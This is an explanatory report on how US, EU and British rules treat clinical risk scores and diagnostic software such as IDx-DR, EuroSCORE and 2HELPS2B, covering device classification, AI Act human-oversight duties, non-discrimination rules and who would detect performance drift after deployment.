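In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. It was the first authorised device to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image or the result. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result. If it finds more than mild retinopathy, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another test in 12 months.

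The company tested the system on 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy, at ten American primary care sites. It locked the software before the trial. Ordinary staff with no experience of photographing retinas took the pictures after brief training. Experts at an independent reading centre then graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and 819 people had usable results from both:

| | More than mild retinopathy, according to the experts | Mild or none |
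|---|---|---|
| Positive result from the software | 173 | 65 |
| Negative result from the software | 25 | 556 |

The system detected 87.4% of the people with the disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. The company had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance. Because only 198 people had the disease, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 82% to 91%.

Even with this system, the 238 people with positive results would go to an eye specialist, who could identify the 65 false alarms. No clinician would read the photographs of the 581 people with negative results, of whom 25, or 4.3%, had the disease. The test a year later gives another chance to detect the disease in those 25.

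Permission to work this way did not depend on anyone being able to follow the calculation. IDx-DR uses neural networks to look for particular signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, which makes its design easier to understand than that of a single large network. But primary care staff can't work through it, and the FDA did not require them to. Its conditions for this type of device include:

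- documentation and testing of the software
- clinical evidence of its accuracy under the expected conditions of use
- a training programme for the people who take the images, and tests of whether the training works
- a protocol that identifies which technical changes could affect safety or effectiveness

The authorisation also specified the camera and the patients. A readable rule for analysing the same photographs would have needed authorisation too, because software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption.

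This kind of evidence is easier to collect for a diagnosis than for a ten-year risk, because any retinopathy is already present on the day of the test. A company that wanted its software to prescribe statins automatically when the risk is above 10% would also have to show that these prescriptions do patients more good than harm.

### Risk calculators under European device law

In the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. The official interpretation, which isn't legally binding, is in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), written by representatives of the member states. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's explanation of that guidance, says that whether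 software is a medical device depends almost entirely on what its maker claims it does, not on how it works.

A program that only stores or displays a published risk table is generally not a medical device. A program that calculates a risk from a patient's data to guide treatment generally is one, with no exemption for calculations the doctor can check. A calculator that uses blood test results, as MELD does, may fall under the separate regulation for laboratory diagnostics.

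For other medical software, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation sets the risk class:

| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, where a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, where a decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III |
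| Monitors processes in the body | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

An independent body has to assess the maker's work before a product in class IIa or higher goes on sale. The class depends on the harm a decision could cause, so a two-item score for choosing cancer treatment could be in a higher class than a neural network that helps doctors choose an acne cream.

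Rule 11 applies to information that people use to make decisions, so a doctor's review does not exempt a calculator from it, although such review can exempt one from US device rules. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying its device rules and moving some medical software down to class I, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026).

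### Whether logistic regression is AI under European law

A calculator may also have to comply with the EU's AI Act if it counts as an AI system. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* quotes the legal definition, whose central phrase is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations. This could be read as covering almost any model fitted to data, or only those that go beyond ordinary statistics.

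The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (final version, 29 July 2025) were meant to settle such questions, but their treatment of logistic regression has been read in two ways. The law firm Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* lists it among the traditional optimisation methods that can infer but do not exceed "basic data processing". On a broad reading of that exclusion, EuroSCORE would fall outside the Act.

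ICCL replies that the exclusion covers only systems for improving mathematical optimisation, and that regression used for anything else remains within the definition. This seems the better reading, because EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die after heart surgery and doesn't speed up an optimisation method. But only the courts, not the guidelines, can give a binding interpretation, so a company that relies on the exclusion is taking a risk.

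The Act's exception for rules defined by people is also hard to apply to points scores. 2HELPS2B would probably be outside the Act if a committee of doctors had chosen its six items and their points. But an algorithm chose them from patient records, which makes the score look more like the product of machine learning. Two identical scorecards could therefore have a different legal status because of how their developers made them.

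### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, if device law requires an independent body to assess it. That usually means software in class IIa or above. Article 14 then requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

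- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output, in a particular case
- interrupt the system

The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Article 14 doesn't require a person to review every output of a medical system, though it has a rule of this kind for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In most of those cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it.

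A hospital could therefore argue that it complies if trained staff monitor a risk score, look into doubtful cases and can switch it off. The argument is weaker for a system that acts immediately, because staff can hardly disregard an output in a particular case if they learn of it only after the pharmacy has dispensed the drug. A delay between the prediction and the action, with a list of pending cases that a doctor can open, would give staff a chance to intervene without requiring them to review every case.

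A transparent model makes some of these tasks easier. A doctor can interpret a 2HELPS2B total by looking at which items are ticked. But awareness of automation bias has to come from training and screen design. A simple score may even encourage the bias if doctors think it is too simple to be wrong.

### The British test for calculators

British guidance gives the most weight to simplicity. The regulator, MHRA, says in *Appendix 2*, a one-page guide to clinical calculators, that a calculator is unlikely to be a medical device if the intended user can easily verify the result.

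| Calculator | Example | Likely to be a device? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds whole-number points | ABCD², for stroke risk after a near-stroke | No |
| Uses a few variables and basic arithmetic | Parkland formula, for fluids after burns | No |
| Uses more variables and brackets | Estimated clearance of certain antibiotics | Yes, as it is not always easy to verify |
| Needs a scientific calculator or spreadsheet | Complex cardiovascular risk scores | Yes |
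| Uses linked tables that the user can't see | | Yes |

The MHRA tells makers of calculators to consider how numerate their users are and to have evidence from user studies that those users can verify the calculation. A calculator linked to a specific drug or device is likely to count as a medical device, however simple it is.

A program that adds up 2HELPS2B points would probably pass this test. It might fail if it also used a hidden table to convert a total of 2 into a 27% risk, because the doctor couldn't check that step. Showing the table would solve the problem.

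The MHRA says that a calculator that takes data from a patient's record is likely to be a medical device if the user can't easily verify the data or the calculation. The QRISK2 calculator in SystmOne fails on both counts, because it takes data from the record and uses a complex formula to score cardiovascular risk. The SystmOne fault shows why the condition about data is sensible, since a doctor could have repeated the calculation correctly using data that lacked a diagnosis.

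For the MHRA, verifying a result means checking the arithmetic, not the accuracy of the predicted risk. The regulator asks makers to always give the formula and the research behind it, but a score that performed badly in every validation study could still pass the test for simplicity.

The MHRA published draft regulations in May 2026 that would bring many British device classes closer to the EU's. But the law firm Latham & Watkins expects medical software in Great Britain to remain generally in class I, the lowest class, where manufacturers usually declare their own compliance. The firm expects the regulations to be adopted in December 2026 and to take effect in June 2027. Even then, a cardiovascular calculator could need an independent assessment in the EU but not in Great Britain.

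### What each regime depends on

| Regime | Transparency | Evidence of accuracy | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Doctors must be able to review the basis of a recommendation, but the model need not be simple | Doctors need the validation results as part of that basis | Must be advice to professionals that is not time-critical |
| US authorisation of IDx-DR | Users do not need to follow the calculation | A clinical trial was central | Limited to certain patients, images and equipment |
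| EU device law | A readable formula gives no exemption | The maker must provide clinical evidence | Largely decides whether software is a device and in which class |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to interpret the output | Other articles cover accuracy | Affects whether the system is high-risk and how much oversight it needs |
| British calculator test | An easily verified sum can keep a calculator outside device law | The maker should cite the research, but the test does not measure accuracy | The calculator must have a medical purpose to be a device at all |

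A company that wants hospitals to act on its score without review therefore gains little from publishing the formula. In the United States, the company loses its exemption from device law if it removes the doctor's review, and the European Union offers no such exemption. In Britain, a simple score may stay outside device law, but only because regulators assume that the user could check the calculation.

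## Monitoring duties for clinical models in use

If a score is not covered by device law, its maker does not have the duties that this law imposes after a product goes on sale. For example, new surveillance rules for devices took effect in Great Britain in June 2025, but they probably do not apply to the maker of a simple points calculator.

In the United States, three parties share the job of monitoring a clinical model: its maker, the supplier of the hospital's record software, and the hospital. Their duties concern complaints, injuries, disclosure and discrimination. None of the American rules discussed below explicitly requires anyone to compare a model's predictions with patients' outcomes at regular intervals.

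### Complaints and adverse events

Medical device makers must handle complaints, report adverse events and meet any conditions the FDA attached when it authorised their product. These duties work best when a fault causes an obvious injury. If an infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose, a nurse will probably notice and report it.

A badly calibrated risk score rarely causes an event that anyone would think to report. By 2011, EuroSCORE predicted nearly three deaths for every one that occurred. If a patient declined heart surgery because of such a prediction and died of heart disease two years later, the death would look like the result of the disease and the patient's choice.

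The conditions attached to an authorisation can also miss drift. For devices like IDx-DR, they include a protocol for identifying which technical changes could affect safety or effectiveness, but a change in the patients alone involves no technical change to assess.

### Drafts, questions and postponed duties

In January 2025, the FDA published more specific draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which its website marks "Not for implementation". An earlier FDA agenda put the final version, which will not bind companies, on its second-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has since given it higher priority and hopes to finish it during the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

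In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. The agency was interested in "strategies for identifying and managing performance drift" (Newberger, *Request for Comments*, 2025). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists performance metrics, data sources and the triggers for reassessing a device among the topics. A binding monitoring rule would have to settle all of these, but the FDA was still collecting opinions about them. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change.

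On 18 August, FDA (2026) issued the next document, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Comments closed on 19 October, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that this paper isn't guidance or policy either. The paper concerns software that can give different answers to the same question, so it doesn't cover a locked points score. But two of its ideas would matter for any model that a hospital wants to use without reviewing each prediction.

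One approach is to regulate a device according to how much harm a wrong output could do and how independently the device acts. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range from providing information, such as a health risk score, to prescribing drugs. The two statin products in the previous section would fall at opposite ends of this range, because one shows the doctor a risk of 11% and the other sends the prescription to the pharmacy.

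The other idea is to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, had already stressed monitoring in January 2026 while promising a more "deregulatory" approach to AI, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026). Accepting more uncertainty is reasonable if monitoring finds errors quickly, but a small hospital may need years to find one. To protect patients in small hospitals, the FDA would therefore have to require makers to pool outcomes from many hospitals.

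In the European Union, device makers already have surveillance duties under the Medical Device Regulation. Article 72 of the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them, but the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A European hospital that installs a risk model at the end of 2026 therefore can't yet count on the Act's high-risk duties, including the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

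### A duty on hospitals that covers paper cards

The broadest American duty on the users of clinical models comes from civil rights law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this to "patient care decision support tools" in a rule known as 45 CFR 92.210. The text in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), as it stood in July 2026, has three parts:

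- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- It has an "ongoing duty" to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the six protected characteristics.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The first part has applied since July 2024 and the other two since 1 May 2025. All three cover every hospital, practice or insurer that receives financial assistance from HHS. The department decided at the same time that payments under Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services for older people, count as financial assistance, so the rule also applies to many small practices.

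Simple formulas are not exempt, because the definition of a decision support tool covers any "automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that supports clinical decisions. HHS first proposed the term "clinical algorithms", which it said could mean anything from a flowchart to a complex computer model. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) replaced that term with a more precise one and confirmed that AI is included. A CHADS2 card in a doctor's pocket is therefore a decision support tool, and because it gives a point for being 75 or older, the doctor's hospital has to make reasonable efforts to identify its use.

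The rule also covers some tools that insurers use. HHS names software for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance or whether it is medically necessary. HHS also cites a tool that private Medicare plans used to refuse rehabilitation claims without considering patients' individual circumstances.

A hospital that identifies a protected input doesn't have to remove it. Age raises the CHADS2 score because older people with atrial fibrillation have more strokes, and a score without it would underestimate their risk. The 2HELPS2B card is a less obvious case because it doesn't use age, sex or race, but it does give a point for a prior seizure. The rule's definition of disability includes a record of an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, and some people with epilepsy would qualify. A cautious hospital would put the card on its list, note that the extra point leads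 to more monitoring for these patients, and probably leave the card unchanged.

Transparency helps here because a hospital can read a points score to see whether it uses age or sex. With a black-box model, the hospital has to ask the vendor, who may not give a complete answer.

But a hospital that lists only the tools with protected inputs can leave out an unfair tool and include a fairer one. The liver score MELD-Na put women at a disadvantage although it did not use sex, and MELD 3.0 uses sex to correct this. The general prohibition still applies to tools that are not on the list, but someone has to compare results for women and men to discover this kind of unfairness.

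### How far the duty amounts to monitoring

The word "ongoing" means that a single inventory isn't enough. A hospital that adopted a new score, or a new version of an old one, would have to look again. But the rule doesn't define "reasonable efforts", and it sets no measure of accuracy or interval for checking.

A conscientious hospital might calculate observed-to-expected ratios for each group. Suppose a score predicts the risk of a heart attack within a year, and the clinic treats everyone above 10%:

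| | Predicted heart attacks | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Women | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

The overall ratio is perfect, but the score seems to underestimate women's risk. A woman whose true risk is 12% would get a score of about 9.6% and no treatment. Before changing the score, the clinic would have to consider chance, because even if the predictions were right, there would be 50 or more heart attacks among the women in about 7% of years. A second year with a similar result would be much better evidence. For smaller groups, such as patients of one national origin, a single clinic may never have enough heart attacks to tell whether the score is accurate.

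The duty also covers only discrimination, and no part of 92.210 deals with errors that affect everyone equally. If EuroSCORE's predictions were almost three times too high for both men and women, a hospital that checked carefully for differences between them would find none.

Enforcement depends partly on complaints. A patient has to suspect discrimination to complain, and a woman with a score of 9.6% has no way of knowing that a man with the same true risk would have scored 14.4%. If HHS's civil rights office finds discrimination, it can require the hospital to take remedial action, including for people who are no longer its patients. This could mean reviewing old scores, as British GPs did after the QRISK2 fault. A hospital that fails to give the office the information it requests can eventually lose federal funds.

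Organisations with 15 or more employees must also name someone to coordinate their compliance with the non-discrimination rules. A hospital that wants one person to be responsible for its list of models could add the job to this post, though the rules do not require the coordinator to be a doctor or statistician, or to have the power to switch off a model.

### The end of disclosure rules for record software

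For about two years, hospitals could also rely on disclosures from the companies that sell them electronic record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies these systems. Certification is voluntary, but it affects Medicare payments, and 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system in 2024.

A rule published that year, known as HTI-1, required suppliers of certified systems to support "source attributes" for their decision tools. These are categories of technical information about a tool. Commentators compare them to a model card, a short document that describes how developers built and tested a model. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out the requirement for evidence-based and predictive tools. For predictive tools, suppliers also had to manage risks.

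Many transparent models counted as predictive under the rule. Its definition, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), covered technology based on models that "derive relationships from training data" and produce a prediction or recommendation. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* explains that such a tool may use algebraic equations. The 2HELPS2B score would therefore have counted if a record company had supplied it. The rule applied to tools that record companies supplied, so it placed no such duty on a hospital that programmed the score itself.

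ONC has now withdrawn most of this. Its new rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), it removes:

- the requirement to support source attributes
- the requirement to let users see and change them
- the requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools

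Suppliers also no longer have to submit plans for testing their systems in real use. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) adds that the change ends the documentation and annual reviews that HTI-1 had introduced for AI in record software. An annual review comes close to providing the fixed review date that a monitoring plan needs, so losing it matters more than losing a web page.

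ONC's reason is that suppliers reported little engagement from clinical users. That is believable, because a doctor with ten minutes for a patient is unlikely to read about a model's training data. But the pharmacist or analyst who decides whether the hospital should adopt a tool, and who later investigates why its alerts have doubled, needs the same information. They may open it only twice a year, so counting clicks would understate how useful it is to them.

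Hospitals seem to have agreed. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements for decision tools as they were. ONC revised many other parts of its proposal, removing 14 of 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it did not change its position on decision tools.

The hospital's duties have not changed. It must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use age, sex or race, but it can no longer count on a federal rule to make its supplier provide technical information about them. The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the removed functions will depend on contracts instead, and advises hospitals to review theirs. Some commenters on the proposal feared that suppliers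 would sell these functions to hospitals as premium features. ONC assumes that suppliers will invest their savings rather than lower their prices.

A hospital negotiating such a contract should ask for a list of inputs, notice before each update, a version number in the log, and the right to export predictions so that it can compare them with outcomes. A large hospital group can probably insist on these terms, but a rural hospital with one possible supplier may have to accept the standard contract. If the model is a published points score, the rural hospital can at least read the formula and compare its predictions with outcomes itself.

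### Who would notice drift

An American hospital might use two points scores. A neurologist adds up the first, the 2HELPS2B card, by hand, so no company sells the hospital software for it. The second is a hypothetical sepsis alarm that takes blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results from the patient's record, adds up the points and alerts a nurse when the total reaches 5. The alarm counts as a medical device because the decision is urgent.

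The card has authors but no manufacturer with a legal duty to monitor its performance. Suppose the hospital's patients change, and the risk of a later seizure for those with a score of 0 doubles from the published 3.1% to 6.2%. If 400 patients a year have that score, about 25 will have seizures instead of 12. Most of the extra seizures will probably go unrecorded, because these patients come off the EEG after an hour. If the hospital kept one in ten of them on the EEG as a check, it would expect to see about one seizure a year at the old risk and two or three at the new one. That difference is too small to show that the risk has doubled. The neurologists would have to combine their figures with those of other hospitals, which no rule described here requires them to do.

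Whether staff report a fault in the sepsis alarm depends on the direction of the error. If new blood pressure monitors give slightly lower readings, more patients reach 5 points and the number of alarms rises. Nurses will soon complain, and the maker has to deal with the complaint. If the laboratory renames a code and one of the results stops arriving, patients lose points and the number of alarms falls, but few nurses will complain about having fewer alarms. When a patient with sepsis deteriorates without an alarm, staff may assume it was one of the misses expected with any alarm and not report a fault.

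| What changes | 2HELPS2B card | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A new way of recording an input raises scores | The specialist reading the EEG might notice | Nurses notice the extra alarms, and the maker has to handle their complaints |
| An input goes missing | The neurologist sees the gap when adding up the points | The hospital notices if it checks inputs or counts alarms |
| The risk at each score changes | A group of hospitals could find it by pooling outcomes | The maker could find it if hospitals shared their outcomes |
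| The error is worse for one protected group | The hospital, if it compares groups | The hospital, if it compares groups |

The neurologist's advantage in the second row comes from working out the score by hand. If the hospital programmed the card into its record system, a missing item could silently count as zero, and the card would need the same input checks as the alarm.

The maker of the alarm in the third row is in a much better position to monitor performance than anyone who uses the card, because it could pool outcomes from every hospital that buys the alarm. But it would need records of which patients developed sepsis, including those who never set off the alarm. Complaints and adverse event reports don't contain that information, so the hospitals would have to agree to send it.
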